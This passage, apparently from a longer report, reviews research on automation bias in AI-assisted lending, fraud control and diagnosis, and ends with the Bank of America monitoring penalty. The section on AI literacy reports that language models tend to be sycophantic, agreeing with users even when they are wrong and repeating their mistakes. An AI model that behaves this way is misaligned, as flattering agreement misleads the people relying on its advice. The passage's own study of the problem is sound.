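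In the trial, one group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's advice. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard medical benchmark, plus a confidence rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average confidence that three language models had in the advice. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if that average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

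This is encouraging, because the participants were professionals doing realistic work. But the score covers all six cases and includes points for several things, such as listing the evidence against a diagnosis, so the gain does not show how many more planted errors the physicians caught. The physicians also saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

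Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which makes a warning look more reliable than it would in a bank. Suppose a light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, seven in eight red lights mark an error. If 2% are wrong, only one in eight does. An officer may learn to ignore such a light, like the fraud analyst with her alerts.

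### Errors that models share

Asking several models for their confidence also works less well if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the physicians' trial, one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which had also supplied the advice. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies but could still make the same mistakes as GPT-5.1.

Suppose three rating models each fail to recognise 30% of a credit model's errors, and any error that all three miss gets a green light. If their failures are independent, all three will miss 0.3³ = 2.7% of the errors. If they all fail on the same cases, all three will miss 30%. A bank that tested the rating models one at a time would not notice the difference, because each one misses 30% either way.

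*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing the raters with more accurate models may therefore catch more errors overall but make the remaining errors harder for any of them to detect.

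A vote among models has the same limitation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

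These results come from language models answering exam questions, so they apply only by analogy to credit models, which often work differently. The concern is similar, though, because two credit models trained on the same repayment history will probably both learn the outdated pattern about the applicant's trade. Checking one against the other would then seem to confirm the mistake.

Users may not notice that a second opinion adds little. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the separate verdicts came from separate requests to the same model. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Yet when the verdicts agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost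 no difference to that share.

Shared errors could also lead several lenders to misjudge the same applicant. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those rejected were presumably poor candidates, so the figure does not measure unfair rejections. But an applicant whom one bank wrongly declines cannot assume that another bank's model will avoid the same mistake.

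A payslip is a better check for a mistyped income than another model is, because the typing mistake did not affect the payslip. To check for an outdated pattern, the bank would need recent repayment data from people in the applicant's trade.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A bank could also withhold the score until the officer has made her own decision. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick judgement and make the user think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause before accepting a diagnosis.

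Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They found that forcing functions, such as making people wait for the AI's input, reduced overreliance. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, the measures also made people follow correct advice less often. At least part of the effect was therefore a general drop in agreement with the AI, whereas explanations tend to increase agreement. People also did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chooses software by asking staff what they prefer could reject the version that works best.

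Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies in which giving people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced overreliance. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The measures failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the ones a bank most wants to reach.

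Committing to an answer first also does not prevent people from abandoning it. In a study by Matschak and colleagues, participants gave their own answers before seeing the advice. Over twelve cars, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one an average of 1.0 times and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so the advice made their decisions slightly worse. A delay does not guarantee that people will reject wrong advice either. Mishra and colleagues made everyone spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, and people still accepted about 61% of the wrong advice.

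An independent first decision does provide a list of disagreements. In the earlier example, the model is wrong on 20 of 1,000 applications and the officer alone would be wrong on 60. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 78 applications, including 19 of the 20 that the model gets wrong. Someone who investigates only those 78 files could find nearly all the model's errors. If the officer also makes half of the model's errors, only 10 of them will appear on the list.

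The list is useful only if someone resolves each disagreement with better evidence, such as the payslip. If the officer always keeps her own decision, the bank will end up with her 60 errors instead of the model's 20. If she always defers to the model, her 1,000 decisions will have changed nothing. At two minutes each, those decisions take about 33 hours, nearly a full working week, not counting the time to investigate disagreements. If the bank instead fits the extra step into the existing two minutes, her first decision will be little more than a guess, and most of the disagreements will come from her own mistakes.

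## Training users to spot anomalies

If changing the screen does little to improve a loan officer's judgement, her bank can try training her instead. It could do this in at least four ways: by telling her that the model makes mistakes, by teaching her how such models work, by letting her see the model fail, or by having her practise on files with known answers and giving her feedback. Each method needs its own evidence, because a lecture on neural networks has little in common with practice at finding planted errors.

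### Telling people that the system can fail

Warnings are easy to give, and experimenters give them so routinely that their effect is hard to measure. Skitka and Reichenbach and their colleagues both warned students that the aid could fail, yet some students in each experiment still followed its wrong advice.

Neither experiment included people who used the aid without a warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. Vicente and Matute did find that stressing the risk of error limited an AI's harmful influence. But a general warning doesn't tell an officer what a wrong output looks like.

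### Teaching how models work

Courses in AI literacy go further and explain what AI systems can do, how they produce their outputs and why they go wrong. Before their trial of traffic-light warnings, Qazi and colleagues tested people who had taken such a course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

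Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians then scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which recommendations each participant had received.

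Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the second group were correct. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases with correct advice, it reached the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Some of these correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never read the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

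The trial shows that automation bias can persist after 20 hours of training. Both groups had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it reduced the bias. Untrained physicians given the same flawed advice might have scored 60%, or the same 73%. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of helpful advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, and the trial of warnings also recruited only people with AI training.

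In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose overall, mostly among students who had started badly. The 65 students who improved and the 26 who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the remaining 94 did. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. This study has the same gap, because every student attended the lecture and nobody knows whether they would have done worse without it.

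Some literacy courses also teach people how to question a chatbot. One aim is to counter sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. This could matter when an officer asks an AI assistant whether an applicant "looks unreliable" and its advice merely repeats her own suspicion.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to rank items by how useful they would be for surviving various emergencies. In each of four tasks, participants ranked the items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. After the second task, everyone watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. One group then learned general rules for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave personal assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

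Neither group's final rankings improved significantly. People who began with more wrong items tended to receive advice with more wrong items, and the special training did not significantly reduce the share of users' mistakes that the chatbot repeated. It did make the chatbot less likely to put those mistakes in the same positions as the user had. But the specially trained group had started out worse than the other on a related measure of copying, so part of its improvement may have been a return to the average.

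One literacy course did change behaviour. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word in a text, imitating model answers and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward. A control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then dealt with a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause or steered them towards a particular hotel.

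People who had taken the course had 42% lower odds than the control group of going along with the chatbot. If half the control group had gone along with it, about 37% of the trained group would have done so. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 66% lower odds.

The course may have made people harder to persuade in general without improving their judgement, since persuasion also fell in the charity scenario. The payments offer slight evidence of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the course gave more to the charity than the control group ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so they may compare rather different people. Learning to resist a persuasive chatbot also may not help an officer notice a mistyped income, because reading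 a credit score doesn't involve resisting pleas or flattery.

### Letting people see the system fail

The evidence is better for letting people experience failures, though most of it comes from one Berlin laboratory's simulation of a spacecraft life-support system. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 participants, some of whom saw the automated aid make wrong diagnoses while others were only told that failures might occur. In a 2008 follow-up, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report that the earlier participants who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but watched the system no more closely when the aid indicated no fault.

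The follow-up tested the reverse. It also began with 24 participants, all engineering students, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. Training included ten faults in the life-support system. The aid missed two for half the students and detected all ten for the rest. The students in the first group had to record every fault, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

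Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| What happened in the test | Students with only a warning | Students who had met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

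The groups were tiny (80% is about eight people in ten, and 18.2% is two in eleven), but chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The students who had seen the aid miss faults also looked at more readings while it reported no problem, about 19 a minute compared with 14. But when the aid gave a diagnosis, they checked it no more thoroughly than the other students. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify it.

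The students had learned that the alarm could fail, but did not conclude that the diagnoses might be unreliable too. Lee and See would call this high specificity, which is usually desirable because one bad function does not make a whole system useless. But it makes training harder, and Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the system performs. By analogy, an officer who has practised spotting wrong recommendations to decline may be no better at noticing a debt that the system failed to flag.

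Students who had only been warned had almost caught up by the second missed fault. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure on the job as the others had learned from training. But in the simulation, a missed fault drives the cabin's oxygen or pressure out of its safe range, so the operator can see that something went wrong. A wrongful decline produces no such signal, and an officer could wait years to learn the same lesson. She can learn it in training in her first week, without harming an applicant.

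The later experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues fits this pattern. An early wrong diagnosis made students much less likely to follow another one.

### Reducing a bias without removing it

These results seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey helped run the Berlin experiments, so he knew about them. Whether the results contradict that conclusion depends largely on what "prevented" means.

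In both studies, experiencing a failure cut students' errors at the next failure of the same kind by more than three quarters. This contradicts the review's conclusion if the review meant that training makes no useful difference. However, some students still overlooked faults the system had missed or followed a wrong diagnosis after meeting the same kind of failure, so the experiments agree with the review if it meant that training does not eliminate these errors. The review's conclusion holds up better for instructions alone, since most students who received only a warning overlooked the first fault the system missed.

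A bank should expect a smaller benefit than the students got. The students took their test within hours of the failure, while they still remembered it clearly. They also worked with a system whose readings would expose every error, whereas a loan file would leave many errors hidden.

Training also has to deal with people who check information but miss what it shows. In the follow-up by Bahner and colleagues, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it, so better checking habits would probably have helped. But about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Reichenbach and colleagues note that the proportion was as high as half in this and two similar experiments.

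### Practising with feedback

Practice with feedback might help, because an officer learns immediately which scores were wrong and where the evidence was, which she rarely finds out on the job. Without feedback, practice on a mostly accurate model only gives her more cases that appear clean. This may be one reason Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

There is little direct evidence that feedback helps. The Berlin students who encountered missed faults also received feedback on them, so the experiment cannot show whether the exposure or the feedback helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining lectures with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion, but they did not compare this combination with anything else.

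There is slightly more evidence about what people should practise. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates with stronger programming skills were better at accepting good AI recommendations on programming and rejecting misleading ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on praise, tutors who saw only the AI's verdict answered wrongly in 66.0% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. However, Suresh and colleagues found that knowing a lot about machine learning did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations.

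This suggests that an hour learning to read irregular payslips would help an officer more than an hour learning about neural networks. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody assigned people at random to become programmers or tutors. The tutors' advantage also disappeared when the AI gave written reasons. They did no better than the others on the same questions without AI, so their advantage did not come simply from greater skill at the task. They may have been more confident in their own judgement, which the study of undergraduates also found helpful.

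### A programme for credit reviewers

Suppose a lender employs 40 loan officers, who each review 1,000 applications a week at two minutes apiece. The model is wrong on 2% of the applications. The lender wants to train the officers to spot the errors and find out whether the training works.

The lender starts by collecting real errors from complaints, reversed decisions and its validation team's tests. It keeps those that an officer could catch from the documents in the file in the time she has. Since training in the Berlin experiments helped only with the type of failure it covered, the course includes both wrong recommendations and missing warnings, and both wrongful approvals and wrongful declines. One practice file contains a mistyped income. Another contains a bank statement showing repayments on a second loan, which the system did not flag. The lender holds back a few other kinds of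 error for a test.

Early sessions might contain 10 errors in 40 files, so that officers see plenty of examples in under an hour and a half. But an officer who gets used to that rate may object too readily in her real work. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful, then at a 25% error rate she should object to any output with a sign that is more than three times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. At a 2% rate, the sign should be more than 49 times as common. Later sessions should therefore approach the real error rate, and some should contain no errors, or officers will learn to keep looking until they find one. Later sessions should also run at the normal pace, because an officer who can find an error in ten minutes may miss it in two.

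After each file, the officer learns whether the output was right and which document would have shown it, including when she rejects a correct output. If the course penalised only missed errors, she could do well by objecting to everything. Before she sees the answer, she writes down the income on the payslip and the income the model used. This step is meant to help people who open a document without taking it in. It is untested, but it takes only a few seconds.

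The Berlin experiments followed people for hours, not months, so the lender can only guess how often to repeat the course. It could retest some officers after one month and others after three, then schedule refreshers for when the improvement starts to fade.

To test whether the training works, the lender trains 20 of its 40 officers, chosen at random, and has the other 20 wait. All 40 then take a test of 100 new files. Of these, 80 have correct outputs, 10 contain the kinds of error covered in the course, and 10 contain kinds that no officer has practised. Suppose the results are as follows.

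| Test result | Officers still waiting | Trained officers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, practised kinds of error | 40% | 70% |
| Detection rate, new kinds of error | 30% | 35% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 10% |

Training raises the detection rate across all 20 errors from 35% to 52.5%, but officers become better at telling errors from correct outputs only for the kinds of error they practised. For those, the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate widens from 35 points to 60. For new kinds of error, the gap stays at 25 points because trained officers catch slightly more errors but also question more of the correct outputs.

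Even that slight increase could be due to chance, since each group makes only 200 judgements about new kinds of error. Each officer makes only ten, far too few to rank her against her colleagues. Errors are also ten times as common in the test as at work, so officers will probably catch a smaller share of them on the job.

Whether the course pays for itself depends on which errors the model makes. The figures below are based on the optimistic assumptions that officers perform as well at work as in the test and that a colleague settles every query correctly. Each error costs £2,000 and each needless query £100, as in earlier examples. In 1,000 applications, the trained officers raise 49 more needless queries, costing £4,900. If 15 of the 20 errors are of the kinds they practised spotting, they catch 4.75 more errors on average, which saves £9,500. If only five are, they catch 2.25 more on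 average, which saves £4,500, less than the extra queries cost.

### New models, invisible errors and blanket suspicion

A model update can suddenly move the lender from the profitable case to the unprofitable one. Suppose a new version reads incomes directly from bank statements, which eliminates typing errors, but sometimes counts transfers between an applicant's own accounts as income. Officers who have practised comparing typed figures with payslips may keep doing so and miss the transfers. The lender would need to collect examples of the new errors before it could teach anyone to spot them, and until then it should not assume that last year's detection rate still applies.

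Training also doesn't help officers spot errors that leave no sign in the file, such as those caused by an outdated pattern about applicants' trades. If the lender knows that the model is too harsh on, say, self-employed plumbers, it can correct the model instead of teaching officers to allow for the error. Officers who have been taught to do so may continue after the model is corrected.

Good training can also make people too suspicious. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, average trust in AI on a seven-point scale fell from 5.13 to 4.70 among people who took the course, and from 4.91 to 4.54 among those who watched the history video. The falls were similar, so trust can drop after almost any lesson that mentions AI's limitations, whether or not people get better at recognising errors. An officer who has just found ten errors in forty files has more vivid reasons for distrust. If she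 starts to query every tenth application, she will have less time to properly check the ones that need it.

### Keeping the skill that checking depends on

An officer can recognise a bad recommendation only if she can still judge a loan file herself. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that regular use of AI could erode such skills. Their main evidence comes from aviation, where Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand but had spent most of their careers with highly automated aircraft. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the plane was rusty but largely intact, while their thinking skills had declined much more. They lost track of where the aircraft was and what to do next, and had trouble recognising and handling instrument failures.

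The argument for extending this to AI is that an AI assistant takes over part of the user's judgement, which seems to fade faster than the physical control that an autopilot mostly takes over. This is plausible, but Macnamara and colleagues present it as theory, and in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. The Berlin simulation offers some experimental support, since Manzey and colleagues found that people who had used the most automated aid did worse when they had to return to manual work.

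An officer who assesses loans every day with a score on the screen may not notice the decline, as she would if she had stopped for five years. She has a record of good decisions and cannot easily tell how many of them she could have made alone. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* found that students were somewhat aware of their own overreliance, but the correlation was 0.355, which would explain only about 13% of the differences between them.

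New staff may never learn to spot anomalies themselves. Macnamara and colleagues point out that a learner with a good AI assistant can perform well from the start without learning to do the task, and nobody finds out until the assistant is unavailable or wrong. If a trainee always sees the model's score before making her own judgment, her training results may mostly measure the model's performance.

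The US Federal Aviation Administration responded to the decline in pilots' manual skills by recommending that they periodically fly by hand. A lender could similarly have each new officer assess her first few hundred files without the score, and each experienced officer assess perhaps 20 a month that way. At ten minutes a file, the monthly exercise would take a little over three hours. The lender could then compare each officer's decisions with later repayments on the loans it made, to see whether her judgement was holding up.

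Some lenders will decide that this training is not worth the time. Macnamara and colleagues accept that human skill may become unnecessary for tasks on which AI is nearly perfect in almost all circumstances. A lender could reasonably claim that its credit model is this reliable if it had the evidence, but it could not then still count its officers as a safeguard against the model's mistakes.

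## Reliance on AI in lending, fraud control and investment

Much of the evidence on reliance comes from simulated cockpits, life-support systems and clinics, where mistakes usually become apparent sooner than in finance. The outcome of a financial decision may not be known for months, by which time staff have made thousands of similar decisions, and some outcomes are never known. For example, a lender can have its officers assess some files without the model's score and compare their decisions with later repayments, but only for the loans it makes. It cannot observe whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

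### Applicants who never get the chance to repay

*Credit where credit is due*, a 2025 research note by Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), used a simple credit model that predicts whether a borrower will miss a scheduled payment in the next 12 months. Nobody can tell whether a prediction was right until the borrower misses a payment or the year ends. The lender in the training example has 40 officers who each review 1,000 applications a week, so it would make about two million more decisions in that year.

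A bank can't find out by waiting whether its model was right to decline an applicant. Suppose it declines 100 people in the same trade because the model puts their chance of default at 20%. The bank earns £400 on a loan that is repaid and loses £4,000 on one that defaults, so it breaks even when about 9% of borrowers default. If the model is right, lending to all 100 would lose £48,000. If the model has learned an outdated pattern and only 5% would default, lending to them would earn £18,000. The bank's accounts are the same in both cases because it made none of the loans.

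A bank can be right to decline an applicant who would have repaid. If 100 applicants each had a 20% risk of default, 80 would repay, but the bank would still be right to decline them as a group. A decline is an error if the true risk is below 9%, and a single applicant's repayment can't establish that.

Retraining the model on the bank's own loans won't correct the pattern, because those loans include almost nobody from the trade. Overrides by loan officers provide a little evidence. But if an officer approves the ten tradespeople who look safest and none defaults, she may have picked people who were safer than is typical of the trade. Even if each had a 20% risk of default, there would be about an 11% chance that none of the ten would default.

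The bank could find out by lending to 40 of the 100, chosen at random. It should expect about two defaults if the risk is 5% and eight if it is 20%. If it treats four or fewer defaults as a sign that the pattern is outdated, it will reach the right conclusion more than nine times in ten, whichever risk is correct. The bank would earn about £7,200 on average from the test if the pattern is outdated. If the model is right, the bank would lose about £19,200 on average and leave about eight people with debts they can't repay, which is a good reason to keep such tests small.

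A cheaper option is for the bank to buy data on how applicants it declined repaid loans from other lenders. These people are not a random sample of those it declined, because another lender chose to approve them. They may also have borrowed on different terms. The data would still be better than nothing, but the bank should not assume it shows how all declined applicants would have repaid the bank's own loans.

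### Loan officers who can overrule a model

Some field evidence supports letting lenders overrule a model. In *Machine + man* (2020), Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta ran a randomised experiment with lenders who used an AI-based credit model. Lenders who could adjust the model's assessment made better credit decisions than those who could not. The borrowers were businesses, and a lender may know things about a business customer that the model does not, such as a dispute with a supplier, whereas a branch officer who has two minutes to review a stranger's payslips has much less to add.

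Human discretion seems less useful for preventing discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between candidates for jobs or loans with recommendations from an AI system designed to be either fair or discriminatory. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, but their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also suggested a need for guidance on when to override the system.

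The participants were professionals in the right occupations, so the result is more relevant to banks than those of most laboratory studies. It is also what one would expect when an error is spread across many cases. Suppose a model approves 70% of men and 60% of equally creditworthy women. Any one of the declined women might have been a borderline case. A statistician would need about 350 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. An officer who spends two minutes on each file sees that many applicants in about three days, but she sees them one at a time and has no reason to keep a tally.

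The bank can keep the tally for her, which is probably a better safeguard than asking her to look for bias in individual files. The bank still has to allow for real differences in applicants' finances before concluding that the model is biased.

Neither study reports what share of wrong scores a hurried branch officer would catch. A bank that counts on the officer as a safeguard needs that figure most. There is little evidence from working loan officers, and the much larger body of research on pilots and doctors can only suggest an answer.

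### Whether borrowers can spot the error

Applicants might catch errors that the officer misses, since they know their own finances and have more to lose. In the FCA research note, Belton and colleagues tested whether an explanation would help them do so. They recruited 8,860 British adults online and asked each to imagine being the applicant in five credit decisions. Two of the decisions were correct and three were wrongful rejections. Participants knew that the algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for each right answer.

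One of the wrongful rejections used incorrect data. Its explanation listed a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, the algorithm considered only a past debt collection and ignored favourable facts, including an income of £180,000. In the third, it did not consider relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of four explanations. The first described all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

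| Explanation | Caught the incorrect data | Caught the reliance on one factor | Caught the ignored information | Right on all five decisions, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% |
| Factors used | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% |
| Combination | 95% | 71% | 36% | 78% |
| Combination and rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 75% |

Almost everyone caught the incorrect data, which was a visible anomaly. More information about how the algorithm worked made people considerably less likely to object to the other two errors. Among those who saw only the available data, 51% noticed that the algorithm had ignored information, compared with 31% of those who also saw the algorithm's rule.

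People wrongly challenged the correct rejection only about 5% to 7% of the time, whichever explanation they saw, so they were not just agreeing more with everything. The gap between the detection rate for the ignored information and this false alarm rate fell from about 45 points to 24. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, richer displays mostly changed how often people agreed.

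Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. Their experiment was not designed to test this, but adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation reduced detection of all three errors. The fuller explanations also made people more confident. Of the people who saw only the available data, 72% felt able to challenge a wrong decision, and the figure was four to six points higher in the other groups. A lender that judged its explanations by a customer survey would therefore choose one that made errors harder to detect.

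Detection rates would probably be lower in real lending, because three of the five decisions were wrong and an applicant with an income of £280,000 has an unusually obvious reason to object. Each type of error appeared in only one scenario, so some of the differences between types may come from the details of the case. For the two errors of logic, the answer that counted as right depended on the researchers' own simplified predictions of who would miss a payment.

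### What finance professionals want from an explanation

Staff who choose AI systems have their own priorities. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who had worked with AI in finance, including executives, developers and regulators. The researchers asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain the order.

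The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements a system must meet before anyone considers using it. Ease of understanding then determined whether people adopted it. One interviewee recalled that a business team used to older statistical models could not follow SHAP plots, so the interviewee's group had to explain in simple terms how each factor affected the score.

Treating accuracy as an entry condition is sensible, but it can encourage people to stop thinking about accuracy once the condition is met. One interviewee regarded accuracy as a "solved problem" because the models banks are allowed to use are so stable. This person also described quarterly checks on model performance, so the confidence had some basis. A loan officer who shared that confidence without seeing the checks would have no basis for it. Quarterly checks on a credit model also can't cover the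 applicants it declined.

Ease of understanding is also a risky basis for adoption, because Belton and colleagues found that people were more confident with the explanations that made them worse at spotting errors. Some firms now use language models to put SHAP values into plain words, which would give the officer a second opaque output to check. Another interviewee warned that such explanations may have little to do with the actual input and said they need constant manual checking.

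Evite and colleagues did not analyse the rankings statistically, and their sample leans towards Europe, where regulation is comparatively strict. Their interviews record what professionals say they value but don't measure how often the same people accept a wrong output.

### Too many alerts, and the alert that never comes

Fraud systems can raise more alerts than analysts have time to investigate. In the earlier example, a system that screens 100,000 payments raises 1,089 alerts, of which 90 are real fraud. Suppose this happens every week, each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, and the bank has four analysts who each work 35 hours a week. They can clear 840 alerts, which leaves 249 uninvestigated each week. Unless the bank hires more people, the analysts must either hurry or let the backlog grow.

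Deadlines push financial crime investigators to hurry. In an interview, one professional told Evite and colleagues that investigators have to clear cases within one to three days. Since 11 of every 12 alerts are false, an analyst who closes an alert after a glance will usually be right.

The bank could instead raise the score at which a payment triggers an alert. Suppose this halves the false alerts to about 500 and reduces the real ones from 90 to 75. The backlog disappears, and the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud rises from 8% to 13%. Every figure on the manager's dashboard has improved, but missed frauds have risen from 10 to 25. The analysts cannot correct these errors of omission because the payments never reach them.

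An automated rule can also turn one analyst's error of commission into many errors of omission. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes a system at Bank of America that automatically released payments if their alerts matched criteria an analyst had cleared as a false positive. If the analyst was wrong, the system would repeat the mistake on later payments, and nobody would look at them.

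### The Bank of America penalty

In October 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on the bank. American banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect, for example, that the money comes from crime. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) covers January 2018 to July 2025 and records the bank's admission that it willfully violated the law. In civil cases of this kind, "willfully" can mean with reckless disregard and does not require an improper motive.

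Automated monitoring was central to the case, though the system apparently followed fixed rules, and Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether the bank used AI. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) explains that the system, called Event Processor, gave each alert points, grouped the alerts by customer and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Staff originally set the threshold by judgement, and the bank kept it until December 2023. Some high-risk factors counted for a single point.

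The bank's own tests showed that the 20-point threshold was too strict. Between 38% and 45% of the groups just below it warranted a report, compared with one alert in 12 in the fraud example. Concern about wearing out investigators with false alerts therefore can't justify the threshold. After the bank lowered it, a review of past activity found nearly 8,900 missed reports, involving almost $4 billion.

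According to Crowley and Priamursky, between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity that the system captured from 2019 to 2023 was never investigated. Even investigators who made no mistakes could have dealt with only 56% to 82% of it. The bank also had too few investigators, since 200,000 alerts had no investigator assigned in 2024.

Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) presents the penalty as an illustration of "overreliance on automated monitoring". The bank did rely on the system more than its accuracy warranted, but Legal 500's account suggests that it had evidence of the problem and avoided the cost of acting on it, rather than believing the system too readily. Validation reports repeatedly flagged the problem. In 2023 the bank's head of financial crimes had a manager repeat an unfavourable test, and the second version concluded that the system was working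 as intended. Lowering the threshold was expected to double the number of investigations and require about 750 more staff.

An earlier order supports this reading. The December 2024 *Consent Order* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, cited both unsuitable thresholds for opening investigations and too few resources for carrying them out. The bank neither admitted nor denied those findings. Among other things, the order required the bank to identify activity its automated systems did not cover and review it manually.

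The threshold also affected the brokerage Merrill Lynch. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Merrill Lynch relied on Bank of America's programme, including Event Processor, to help meet its own reporting duties, for which it remained fully responsible. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*, the two firms filed numerous reports after reviewing groups that nobody had investigated.

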